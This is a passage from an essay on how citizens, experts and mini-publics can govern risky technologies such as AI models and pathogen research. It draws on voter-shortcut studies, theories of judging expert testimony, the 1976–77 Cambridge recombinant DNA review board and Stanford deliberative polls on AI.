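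Experts who quietly pursued their own aims would take power away from citizens, even if their policies worked. Christiano therefore needs institutions that keep experts faithful to citizens' aims. Rival parties and interest groups can employ their own experts to check the government's. He also relies on people whose understanding overlaps. One virologist can check another, a ministry's scientific adviser can follow their argument, a minister can follow the adviser, and a journalist can question the minister in terms that voters understand. Nobody has to understand everything, but the system fails without the people between the specialists and the voters. Congress removed some of those people when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment.

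On the proposal to test powerful AI models before release, citizens would decide how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. They might accept a delay of several months if it clearly reduced the chance of an epidemic, and they might want companies rather than taxpayers to pay for the tests. Experts would decide which experiments show whether a model helps a novice grow anthrax, and how long the testers need. They would also advise on whether testing would prevent more harm than outside audits or lawsuits. For research on dangerous pathogens, citizens would decide how much risk of an accident to accept for a better chance of a vaccine, and biosafety specialists would work out which experiments stay within that limit.

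A voter could do her part without knowing what a model weight or a pathogen is. But she votes for candidates, not aims, so she still needs some way to tell which candidates would pursue her aims.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a simple signal, such as who backs a proposal, that lets a person choose without studying it. The best-known evidence that shortcuts work comes from California's vote on car insurance in November 1988. After years of rising premiums and a stalemate in the legislature, voters faced five competing reform measures. Neither main party had backed any of them, and the campaigns spent more than $80 million, most of it from insurers.

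Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, analysed an exit poll of voters in the Los Angeles area. Interviewers tested whether voters knew what the ballot measures would do, and asked separately whether they knew the insurance industry's position on each. The sponsors in the table come from the Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll*, published before the vote. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the votes of poorly informed voters and those of well-informed voters who also knew the industry's position.

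| Measure | Sponsor | Difference if poorly informed voters knew the industry's position | Difference if they didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 100 | Trial lawyers | 0.5 | 27.8 |
| Proposition 101 | A state legislator and an insurance executive | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| Proposition 103 | The consumer advocate Ralph Nader | 0.6 | 49.4 |
| Proposition 104 | The insurance industry | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| Proposition 106 | The insurance industry | 2.0 | 34.8 |

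Poorly informed voters who knew where the insurers stood voted almost exactly like well-informed ones. But voters who knew what the measures contained and not where the insurers stood differed from those who knew both by 6 to 26 points. Nader's measure passed and cut insurance premiums, as Jaffee and Russell (1998) note in *The Causes and Consequences of Rate Regulation in the Auto Insurance Industry*.

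The match is less perfect than it looks, because Lupia's quiz was a poor test of knowledge. It gave people credit for leaving the right boxes blank, so about half of those who guessed at random would have counted as well informed, and so would someone who ticked nothing. If wrong answers lose a point instead, the differences for people who knew the industry's position rise to between 3 and 8 points. These are still smaller than the differences of 11 to 36 points for those who didn't know it, so the main result holds. But an exit poll can't show that the shortcut caused the votes, because people who knew what the insurers wanted may have paid more attention to the campaign.

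Even people who vote as the well-informed do may not be voting for what they want. In November 2008, for *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins surveyed 1,002 voters in San Diego about Proposition 7, which would have made California's utilities get half their energy from renewable sources by 2025. The utilities opposed it, and the campaign against it spent almost $30 million. Voters who knew the utilities' position voted much like those who knew facts about the measure, as Lupia would expect. But neither group was more likely than people who knew neither to vote in line with their own stated views on renewable energy. Overall, 26% voted against those views.

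This test may be too strict. The interviewers had asked about an aim, whether people wanted much more renewable energy even if it raised their bills. Proposition 7 was only one means to that aim, and someone who shared it could reasonably have thought the measure badly designed. Burnett and colleagues reply that, in that case, the people who shared the aim and voted yes were mistaken. Either way, many Californians seem to have known what they wanted but misjudged how to get it, and knowing who opposed the measure didn't help them.

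In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins worked out when advice should help. They argued that a reasoned choice requires "the ability to predict the consequences of actions", not full information (quoted in Newswise 1998). In their basic model, a voter has to choose between two options, and an adviser who may be lying tells her which is better (Lupia 2004). He can persuade her only if she thinks he probably shares her interests and might know the answer. His advice leads her to a good choice only if she is also right about him. If she doubts that he shares her interests, a penalty for lying or a good chance that someone will check his claim can take the place of trust.

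In their laboratory experiments, volunteers earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. An adviser earned money either when the volunteers were right or when they were wrong. Lupia concludes from a range of such experiments that people can choose competently without knowing the details. The model also fairly describes how a government can make AI companies' safety claims more useful to voters. The government can punish false statements and let outsiders repeat the companies' tests.

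### Judging experts without sharing their knowledge

Shortcuts are harder to use when the advisers are scientists who disagree. Suppose a company's scientists say its new model is no more help than a search engine to amateurs trying to make a pathogen, while outside researchers say their own trial found that it helps more. A voter can't check either claim. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence the voter could use instead, and each applies to this dispute.

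| Evidence | What the voter could look for | How it could mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Who answers the other side's points, and who avoids them | A practised speaker can seem better informed than he is |
| Agreement from other experts | Whether other teams have run their own tests and reached the same result | They may all be repeating one source |
| Other experts' opinion of them, including credentials | Who has relevant training and a good reputation among specialists | A prize in machine learning says little about growing anthrax |
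| Interests and biases | Who pays each side, and what each would gain from being believed | A whole field may share a bias |
| Track record | Whose earlier predictions came true | Few past predictions were about disasters |

Goldman thinks Hardwig goes too far in describing a layperson's reliance on experts as blind. In his view, when two experts disagree, she can sometimes have good grounds for thinking that one has better reasons than the other, even though she can't follow either's reasons. If one scientist rebuts every argument his opponent makes, and the opponent rebuts none of his, the most likely explanation may be that the first scientist knows more.

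Goldman uses probability theory to show why just counting experts doesn't work. A warning should change a voter's mind only to the extent that the expert is more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. Suppose a researcher would warn about 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones (these figures are invented). A voter who thought a model had a 50% chance of being dangerous should raise her estimate to 80% if he warns her about it. If a second researcher with the same record does his own test and agrees, she should raise it to 94%. But if the second researcher tends to repeat what the first says, and is as likely to do so when the first is wrong as when he is right, his agreement adds nothing and her estimate should stay at 80%.

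By the same reasoning, two hundred company scientists who all rely on one internal test add little evidence beyond that test. An employee who publicly contradicts the company may deserve more weight than any of them, because she has a lot to lose and probably wouldn't speak out unless she believed what she said.

The company's scientists also have money at stake. Goldman cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of this difference may come from companies choosing to study their most promising drugs. Outside researchers have interests too, since finding a danger can bring them grants and press attention. But most probably have less to lose than someone who owns shares in the company.

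Goldman suspects that track records are the best evidence of whom to trust. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether the astronomer was right. Similarly, a voter can check who correctly predicted what AI models would be able to do by now. Predictions of danger are harder to score. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse, then released it months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The fear looks exaggerated now. But if someone gives each of twenty models a 5% chance of causing serious harm, and nineteen turn out to be harmless, she was right about the risk.

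### Anderson's criteria

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson turned this kind of evidence into a procedure in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). A citizen first ranks sources by expertise, from people with no relevant training to the leaders of the field. She then looks for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest, faked data or repeated misquotation of opponents. Next, she checks whether they behave responsibly, for example by letting other scientists review their work and dropping a claim once others have refuted it. If the experts who pass these checks agree, she should accept what they say.

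Anderson tried the criteria on global warming and found that anyone with an ordinary education and web access could easily use them. Yet surveys showed that American opinion differed from the scientific consensus. Being able to check experts is apparently not enough if people don't do it, or if their political side has already told them whom to believe. Journalists could do some of the checking for everyone else. A Reuters Institute (2026) paper on journalism and expertise covers Anderson's criteria in a chapter called "You're gonna have to trust somebody".

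Applying the criteria also takes some understanding of how scientists work. Douglas thinks citizens need this understanding more than they need particular facts (*Science, Values, and Citizens*). Someone who doesn't know that scientists routinely revise their conclusions may mistake a change of mind for dishonesty.

In the dispute over the new model, the company's scientists have a conflict of interest, but they probably know the model best. If the company won't let any outsider repeat its test, a voter can reasonably discount its reassurance. The voter can also discount the outside researchers' claims if they describe their trial to newspapers but won't show the results to other scientists. If neither side has any virologists, neither is expert on half of the question. A voter can easily find all this out, and it could expose a dishonest or careless side. But if both sides behave well and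 still disagree, the criteria don't give the voter an answer. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether laypeople who try to choose between conflicting experts reliably end up with better-justified beliefs.

### Whom people trust on AI

The public already seems to apply one of these tests, the one about interests. In October 2026 a progressive American polling project asked people to pick the three bodies they would trust most to regulate AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the results:

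| Body | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside the government and the AI industry | 48% |
| A new federal agency for AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations | 21% |
| None of those listed | 17% |

Independent experts came first, but fewer than half of respondents chose them, even though each respondent could choose three options. The option also describes experts anyone would want, without naming any. The government would probably have to appoint these experts, pay them and give them the power to stop a release, so an independent body might lose some of its appeal once it existed.

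*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review of surveys mainly from the United States and Britain, found a similar lack of enthusiasm for existing institutions. There was general support for regulation but only low to middling trust in technology companies to manage AI, and often not much more in governments.

Trust is also associated with people's policy preferences. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023 in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. They may have been using trust as a shortcut to a policy, but someone who already dislikes regulation may also say that she trusts the companies,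 and one survey isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. If trust does shape people's policy preferences, misplaced trust could lead them to support rules that work against their aims, and less informed people seem to rely more on technology companies.

### When aims and means can't be separated

Critics of Christiano's division of labour argue that experts can't find the means without also making choices about aims. For example, the cut-off in a safety test depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose releasing a dangerous model would do harm *D*, and holding back a harmless one would do harm *C*. If the testers think there is a probability *p* that the model is dangerous, they should block it when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *D*). If *D* is 99 times *C*, they should block any model with more than a 1% chance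 of being dangerous, but the cut-off rises to 10% if *D* is only nine times *C*.

Estimating *p* is a job for experts, but comparing *D* with *C* means weighing possible deaths against delayed access to a useful product. A testing body that picks a cut-off has made this comparison, even if it doesn't say so. Lacey points out in *How Trustworthy and Authoritative Is Scientific Input into Public Policy Deliberations?* that values also enter earlier, by affecting which risks scientists look for and how much evidence they require. For example, if testers only check whether a model helps with weapons, someone has decided that its effects on lonely teenagers matter less or are another agency's responsibility.

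Defenders of the division can reply that experts should bring such choices back to elected politicians. The testing body could describe three cut-offs, say how many harmless models each would delay and how many dangerous ones it would probably miss, and let the legislature choose. This is a good way to run an agency, but it requires politicians to understand the options, and voters who want to judge those politicians must at least know that the choice exists.

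People also care about means for their own sake. To catch someone trying to make a pathogen, a government might require AI companies to scan all users' conversations and report suspicious ones. Many people would object even if it worked. Christiano could treat privacy as another aim for citizens to choose, to be weighed against safety. But a voter who didn't know that protecting her from epidemics could threaten her privacy would not think to mention privacy to her representatives. To state her aims fully, she has to know something about the options, which is part of policy understanding.

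Dividing the work so that citizens set aims and experts choose the means works best when the aim is simple and the means don't affect much else, as when a central bank has to keep inflation near a target. It probably works for much of the detail in AI testing and laboratory safety. It works badly for deciding whether to build superintelligence, where people disagree mainly about what they would be giving up.

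### When the signals fail

Anderson's procedure ends with a consensus, and there isn't one on the dangers of advanced AI. AI experts differ widely even on whether people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. A voter can still use her aims to decide. If she thinks an epidemic would be 99 times as bad as a delay, she will prefer the delay whenever the chance of an epidemic is above 1%. She doesn't need to know which scientists are right, only that a trustworthy minority she can't dismiss thinks the danger is real. Someone who cares more about getting new medicines soon could see the same disagreement and want the model released. Both would be using the experts' disagreement sensibly, provided they resisted the common temptation to believe whichever experts agree with them.

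Rich interests can also buy the signals that voters rely on. In his doctoral thesis, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (1991), Lupia showed that rational voters who lack certain kinds of information can vote for the outcome they like least, and that rich interests can exploit this. In 1988 the California insurers passed some of their money through groups that sounded as if they spoke for consumers. AI executives and investors back a network of political funds called Leading the Future, and voters can't tell from its name who pays for it either.

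Disclosure is the usual remedy, and Lupia recommends making it easier for people to "follow the money". Disclosure helps most when it reaches people who weren't looking for it. Burnett and colleagues suggest printing more useful information on the ballot paper, where voters see it just before they decide, though they warn that whoever writes it would gain a lot of influence.

Choosing whom to trust is harder still when no familiar group has taken a side, or when familiar groups' positions are hard to interpret. Everyone understood that insurers wanted higher profits, so drivers could learn something about a measure from insurers' support for it. AI companies, by contrast, don't always agree. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill that required developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans, while technology trade groups opposed it. A voter who knew Anthropic's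 position could have concluded that the bill was a serious attempt at safety, or that it would burden Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic. Most voters have probably never heard of any organisation that has a position on research with dangerous pathogens.

People who are unsure what a measure would do often vote against it. In San Diego, 36% of those who wanted more renewable energy voted no on Proposition 7, while only 13% of those who didn't want it voted yes. Burnett and colleagues read this as a "defensive no", which is reasonable when the existing situation is tolerable. But voting no on a proposal to restrict AI models or experiments with viruses leaves companies and laboratories free to continue, so a voter who means to be cautious may accept the larger risk. To do better without studying the subject, she would need advice from people who had studied it, had nothing to gain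 from her vote and wanted roughly what she wanted.

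## The case for informing a small sample of citizens

A voter who hasn't studied a technology could take advice from a random sample of citizens who have. No government can teach millions of people about AI models or dangerous pathogens, but it can pay a few hundred to spend several days studying the subject, question opposing experts and report what they think. If they are chosen by lottery, they should resemble the rest of the public in age, income, politics and initial opinions, so their conclusions are evidence of what the public would think after doing the same work. Political scientists call such a group a mini-public. Examples include citizens' assemblies, whose members write joint recommendations, and deliberative polls, whose participants fill in questionnaires privately.

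The sample can be small because its margin of error depends on the number of people in it and hardly at all on the size of the country. For a random sample of *n* people who divide about evenly on a question, the margin of error is roughly 1/√*n*, or about 3 percentage points for 1,000 people, 7 for 200 and 14 for 50.

Members of a small group also have more reason to study than voters do. In the earlier example, reading about AI policy costs a voter $200 and would be worth $1,000 if she alone chose the government, but almost nothing in a national election. On a panel of 101 people whose verdict is binding, she would break a tie about 8% of the time if each of the others were equally likely to vote either way, so the reading would be worth about $80. On a board of nine it would be worth about $270, which is more than it costs, but a sample of nine has a margin of error of 33 points, far too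 large to represent the public. Organisers of larger panels usually pay people to attend, and most members probably prepare partly because they will have to discuss the subject with strangers.

### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, began developing the deliberative poll in the late 1980s and held the first one in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). The procedure is usually as follows:

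1. The organisers draw a random sample and ask its members what they think and know about an issue.
2. They invite these people to an event, in person or online, and send them a briefing with the main proposals and the arguments for and against each.
3. The participants discuss the proposals in groups of about ten, with a moderator, and agree on questions for the experts.
4. Experts who disagree with one another answer the questions in front of everyone.
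5. The participants answer the original questionnaire again. They don't have to reach agreement.

Suppose support for testing AI models before release rises from 50% to 62% among the participants. The discussion may have caused the rise, but so could an AI scandal in that week's news or answering the same questions twice. Organisers therefore also survey a control group, a similar sample of people who don't attend. If support in the control group rises from 50% to 57%, the estimated effect of the event is 12 − 7, or 5 percentage points.

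A control group can't separate the effects of the briefing, the experts and the other participants, or show whether people had good reasons to change their minds. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that changes of opinion after deliberation were related to people's uptake of well-reasoned arguments. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the arguments caused the changes. A control group also can't correct for an unrepresentative sample. People who give up a weekend to discuss policy are probably more interested in politics than people who refuse, and may differ from them in ways the organisers haven't measured.

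The effects of deliberation can last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) studied more than 500 randomly selected American voters who had met to deliberate on national issues. About a year later, the participants still differed from a control group in how they voted.

### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had already tried something similar in 1976. The subject was recombinant DNA, then a new technique for cutting DNA and joining pieces from different organisms. Biologists themselves had raised concerns about it. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that in 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was planning to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Another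 scientist telephoned Berg to object, because the bacteria that might end up carrying the virus's genes belonged to a species that lives in the human gut.

After the Asilomar meeting, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, wrote safety guidelines that sorted experiments into four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the university announced a public meeting about it in the classified advertisements of a local paper, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Several of Harvard's own biologists thought the laboratory unsafe. In June 1976 the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been fighting Harvard for years, learned of their dispute from a newspaper story.

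Vellucci called public hearings. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* records him telling the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", by which he meant abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople. Distinguished scientists spoke on both sides. The city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments at P3 and P4, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The council later extended the moratorium. It also set up a citizens' board to advise it on the danger to public health.

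The city manager appointed nine residents, none of whom did scientific research. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) lists a nurse, a social worker, two physicians, a businessman, a saleswoman, a university teacher, a homemaker and an engineer. The acting health commissioner, who chaired the board at first, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. This probably explains why most accounts mention eight members. The board met for over four months and ran its meetings rather like a trial. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours.

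Nobody tested the members' knowledge before and after, so the evidence of what they learned comes from their reasoning. Sheldon Krimsky, the university teacher on the board, wrote that scientists who called the research free of risk often had little hard data and argued from analogy or evolutionary theory, or extrapolated from a few results. Some members saw that a test under ideal conditions might not show what would happen in a working laboratory. The board also noticed that the NIH guidelines dealt mainly with organisms that would spread and cause illness quickly, and that an organism might instead do harm years later. It therefore recommended a national registry of laboratory workers so that researchers could follow their health.

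The members concluded that neither the risks nor the benefits were properly known, according to *One city's concern*, a press report from February 1977. They had considered requiring proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt", which, if applied strictly, would presumably have forced them to recommend a ban. Instead they agreed unanimously that research at P3 should go ahead with more safeguards than the NIH required. The council put their main proposals into law on 7 February 1977, by nine votes to none. The table shows the main rules in the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) and the worry each seems to address.

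| Rule | Worry |
|---|---|
| P3 experiments must use a host that meets a higher NIH standard of biological containment, such as bacteria that rarely survive outside a laboratory | Physical barriers may fail |
| Scientists must test the new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics | Doctors might be unable to treat an infection |
| Institutions must try to monitor workers' gut bacteria, and must investigate and report unusual illnesses | Workers might carry an organism out of the building |
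| Each institution's safety committee should include technicians and a member of the community | Senior scientists would otherwise be supervising themselves |
| A city committee reviews proposals and visits laboratories | The institutions might not enforce the rules |
| Nobody may do experiments that need stricter containment than this | An accident in a crowded city could harm many people |

The health commissioner could close a laboratory that broke the rules, and the fine was $200 a day.

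Scientists on both sides praised the board. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that the biologist George Wald, who opposed the research, told the student newspaper that the board had "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, objected only that the board's rules for P3 would have been safe enough for P4. The board's chairman, Daniel Hayes, replied that the NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3, and that the extra precaution was only a small burden on researchers. Hayes, a layperson, could make this policy argument about a technical rule without knowing more biology than Meselson.

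Some researchers found the rules more burdensome than Hayes expected. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to his university that Cambridge forbade work that was legal under the NIH guidelines. Harvard's biologists had to borrow space elsewhere until their laboratory was ready. Cambridge Day reported in 2026 that no known public health crisis anywhere had been linked to recombinant DNA. The scientists who called the danger small seem to have been mostly right. That doesn't make the board's caution a mistake, because in 1976 those scientists couldn't show that they were right.

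The rules didn't drive the biotechnology industry away either. According to Cambridge Day, 130 biotech companies have permits in the city. *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) argues that the strict ordinance unexpectedly helped to anchor the industry there. Scheffler's archival evidence partly supports this. When Biogen was choosing a site in 1980, one of its executives wrote that Cambridge had already fought its battle over the research, while surrounding towns remained unpredictable. Biogen negotiated to revive the ordinance, which the city had accidentally repealed in 1978. But the company's scientific advisers insisted on being close to Harvard and MIT, and that proximity was probably the stronger attraction.

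Park and Thacher thought the board had shown that "non-experts could judge experts". The board did show that a few laypeople with enough time could understand a technical dispute and write a workable policy. It is much weaker evidence that a mini-public can speak for everyone else, because it had only eight or nine members, two of them doctors, and the city manager chose them. Krimsky was also sympathetic to Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group whose members had campaigned against the laboratory. Park and Thacher were writing in that group's magazine. A different city manager could have appointed a board that would have approved anything Harvard wanted.

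### Deliberative polls on AI

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has since brought random samples together to discuss AI. In October 2025, it assembled 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado for *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed the proposals in Colorado's 2024 AI law, which covers programs that help make decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a flat, rather than chatbots. The topics were AI at work, in health care and in housing, consumers' rights, and the legal duties of companies that develop or use such programs.

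*Colorado 2024 SB205 Engrossed* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) includes a summary of the bill that shows roughly what the participants had to weigh. A company using a high-risk system would have to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, assess the system's impact and run a programme to manage its risks. A developer that learned from a credible report that its system had probably caused discrimination would have 90 days to tell the state's attorney general. Weighing these duties takes little technical understanding, but participants do need to know that a program can discriminate without being programmed to, for example because it learned from a firm's past hiring decisions. They can then ask whether a yearly assessment would catch this and who should pay for it.

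The size of the samples limits what such a poll can show. If a question divides people evenly, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 9 points between the national participants and their control group, and up to about 18 points between the two Colorado groups. Comparing each person's answers before and after makes the estimates more precise, though how much depends on how stable people's opinions are. Even so, with 52 people, the Colorado poll can detect only a large change.

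In an earlier deliberative poll, Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues tested whether learning about AI in public services changes people's support for it. Participants considered using AI to decide where to resettle refugees, to help run a welfare-to-work programme and in parole decisions. After learning more about these uses, they were more supportive of them overall, according to a summary by CDDRL, Stanford's centre for research on democracy. The study had a control group and measured opinion before and after the event, so it is better evidence that the event caused the change than the surveys in which people who know more about AI also like it more.

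Support followed information, which seems to fit the deficit model, but the participants learned about particular uses of AI as well as how it works. Someone with a vague fear of computers deciding who leaves prison may be reassured to hear exactly what the program does and who makes the final decision. Details of another use could have the opposite effect, so we can't infer from this result how people would react to learning that a language model can help someone make a pathogen.

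People also became more positive about AI in a much larger exercise that the lab ran with Meta. It brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States in 166 small groups to discuss how chatbots should behave, with a control group in each country. They considered, for example, whether chatbots should seem human and whether users should be allowed to have romantic relationships with them. The shift was especially clear among people who had been unfamiliar with AI, and the views of users and non-users moved closer together.

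In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI agents, which plan and act for their users, with 503 people from the United States and India. According to its report, *People Shaping AI*, the participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. But they were open to these riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. Like the Cambridge board, they preferred conditions to a simple yes or no. People may tend to do this when they have time to think about a technology, or they may do it because organisers offer them a list of safeguards.

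### Who chooses the briefing

Whoever runs a mini-public decides what its members read and which experts they meet, and could use that control to steer them toward a particular answer. The worry is greatest when a company pays. The partners in the forum on agents were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, all of which have an interest in how people see AI. Random selection doesn't solve this problem, because a slanted briefing can mislead even a representative sample.

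The usual reply is that people with opposing interests should check the materials. Academics and non-profit organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the agent forum's briefing for balance and accuracy, and some of them answered participants' questions. This vetting should catch false statements and missing arguments, but is less likely to catch a narrow agenda. The forum's question was how companies should develop and deploy agents, so a participant who thought companies shouldn't build agents at all had little chance to win others over.

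Cambridge had the same problem without any corporate sponsor. The council had asked the board only about hazards to health, and the board said the wider philosophical questions were beyond its charge. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA from the start, told the Crimson that the debate had "completely ignored" deliberate misuse, including bioterrorism. The board spent a hundred hours on how an organism could escape by accident, but what a hostile government might do with the technique could have been at least as important a question.

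But the board had some protection against being steered that a weekend event lacks. Its members helped decide which issues remained unresolved, and they heard from laboratory technicians and dissenting scientists as well as from the NIH. Park and Thacher thought that organised local critics mattered a great deal, because without them the board might have heard only what Harvard, MIT and the NIH agreed on. A mini-public that can call its own witnesses and add questions to the agenda is harder to steer, though it takes longer and costs more. Organisers could also test for slant by splitting the sample randomly in half and giving each half a briefing written by an opposing side. If the halves reached very different conclusions, nobody should put much weight on either.

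### Why everyone else should accept the result

People who did not take part in a mini-public know no more than before. Lafont objects that they would be deferring to it blindly, since its members may have come to disagree with them while learning. Random selection guarantees at most that the members began with roughly the same range of views as the public. If deliberation changes the members' opinions, as it is supposed to, they will no longer be representative in their views, which is where it matters most.

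It is also difficult to infer one person's informed opinion from a sample's. Suppose support for a rule rises from 50% to 62% among participants, entirely because of what they learned. An opponent who didn't take part can infer that about 62% of the public would support the rule if informed, but not that she would be among them. Organisers could help her by publishing how many of the participants who initially opposed the rule changed their minds, and why. If most did, for a reason she found convincing, she would no longer be deferring blindly.

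Cambridge provides evidence on both sides. When Biogen applied to open its laboratory, a former member of the board spoke at a hearing as "Mrs. Average Citizen". She said that she and her neighbours were very frightened and that industry was once again coming to "an uninformed population". Four years after the board's unanimous verdict, her neighbours had evidently not absorbed what it had learned, and she herself wasn't reassured about commercial use. By 1982, however, no residents came to oppose Biogen's plan to expand. Promises of jobs and taxes, which won over even Vellucci, seem to have helped, so the lack of opposition wasn't simply deference to the board.

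Next door in Somerville, which had no board of its own, about 200 residents met in early 1981 to discuss a laboratory that another company, the Genetics Institute, wanted to build. An alderman told the scientists that the subject had frightened scientists five years earlier, and asked how they thought people in Somerville felt about it. The company gave up the site. The neighbouring city's careful study had apparently done little to settle the matter for people who hadn't taken part in it.

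Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, is more optimistic. From case studies in California, Kentucky and Colorado, she concludes that Americans are willing to accept the outcomes of deliberative bodies, though she has reservations about representativeness and accountability. Their willingness doesn't show that they have good reason to accept those outcomes, but a mini-public does pass several of the tests Goldman and Anderson suggest for experts. Its members have studied the subject, most have nothing to sell, and they don't depend on the industry for their careers.

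The safest use of a mini-public may therefore be to study an issue and advise voters, who keep the final decision. In 2004 the government of British Columbia had an assembly of 160 randomly chosen citizens study voting systems for most of a year. They recommended a new one, which almost 58% of voters supported in a 2005 referendum, just short of the 60% the government required. When the province voted on the same system again in 2009, only 39% were in favour. Perhaps fewer voters remembered the assembly by then, or perhaps the opposing campaign was better. In either case, an assembly's advice seems to need repeating to reach people who didn't take part.

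### Whether governments listen

A government can also ignore the result. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) gives reason to expect this. It examines how the governments of the United States, Colombia and Australia each consulted their citizens about AI. These consultations were open calls for comment, which anyone could answer, and not mini-publics.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
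|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models whose weights anyone can download | A roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | Safe and responsible AI |
| Open for comment | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 |
| Responses | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Academia (58%) | Individuals (36% of published responses) |
| What the government did next | Published a report without showing how comments had influenced it | Published the final roadmap six days later, with the draft's structure and content | Published a response that linked people's concerns to planned measures |

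Australia received about 19 responses per million people, while the other two countries received between one and two. The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and many people answered only a few. Colombia didn't attach its draft to the call for comments, and one respondent said the draft had been hard to find.

A mini-public would correct some of these faults. A lottery reaches people who would never look at a government website, and the briefing gives them the information they need to answer. But neither makes a ministry read the answers. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments really changed its policy in response to what it heard. They may be a little hard on Australia, which set up a temporary expert group on AI safeguards and explained how the comments had influenced that decision. It is also hard to tell from published documents whether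 a comment changed an official's mind, and a government may sometimes have good reasons to reject what most commenters want.

Colorado's law shows how easily deliberation and legislation can proceed separately. After the legislature postponed the law, a working group wrote 11 drafts of a replacement over six months. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Working Group Proposes Revamping Colorado AI Act*, the group proposed to drop the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments. Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players* (2026) reports that Robert Rodriguez, the replacement bill's sponsor, told colleagues in May 2026 that he wasn't happy with it but that it was a start. The participants in Stanford's poll had discussed the older proposals only months before, but it is unclear whether the working group took any notice of what they said.

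The Cambridge council, by contrast, adopted nearly everything its board proposed. It had created the board, it had the legal power to act, and it had to decide something soon because its moratorium was about to expire. The board also gave it rules that a lawyer could easily turn into an ordinance. A university or company that organises a deliberation can't supply most of these conditions. A legislature could supply them by commissioning a mini-public before it votes on a bill and, as Dahl proposed, requiring officials to explain any advice they reject. Technology may soon make such exercises much cheaper, since Stanford's online platform already uses AI to help moderate small groups. However, *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern such deliberation well.

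A government can follow its citizens' advice only where it has authority. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and one of Biogen's founders, feared that the Cambridge rules would delay his work, so he did important gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British laboratory for research on biological warfare. Similarly, an AI company could train or release a model in a country whose citizens had never discussed it.

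## The case for keeping dangerous knowledge from the public

Anything a government tells the public about a dangerous technology is also available to people who want to misuse it. If a citizens' panel questioned experts on how terrorists might use a virus and published a full report, terrorists could read it. Some scientists and officials therefore want to keep certain facts from the public, even if this weakens democratic control.

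### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the usual term for this problem, "information hazard", which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The forum post *Types of information hazards* lists the types he identified. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An attention hazard comes from pointing out that some information is especially powerful or relevant, even if anyone could already have found it.

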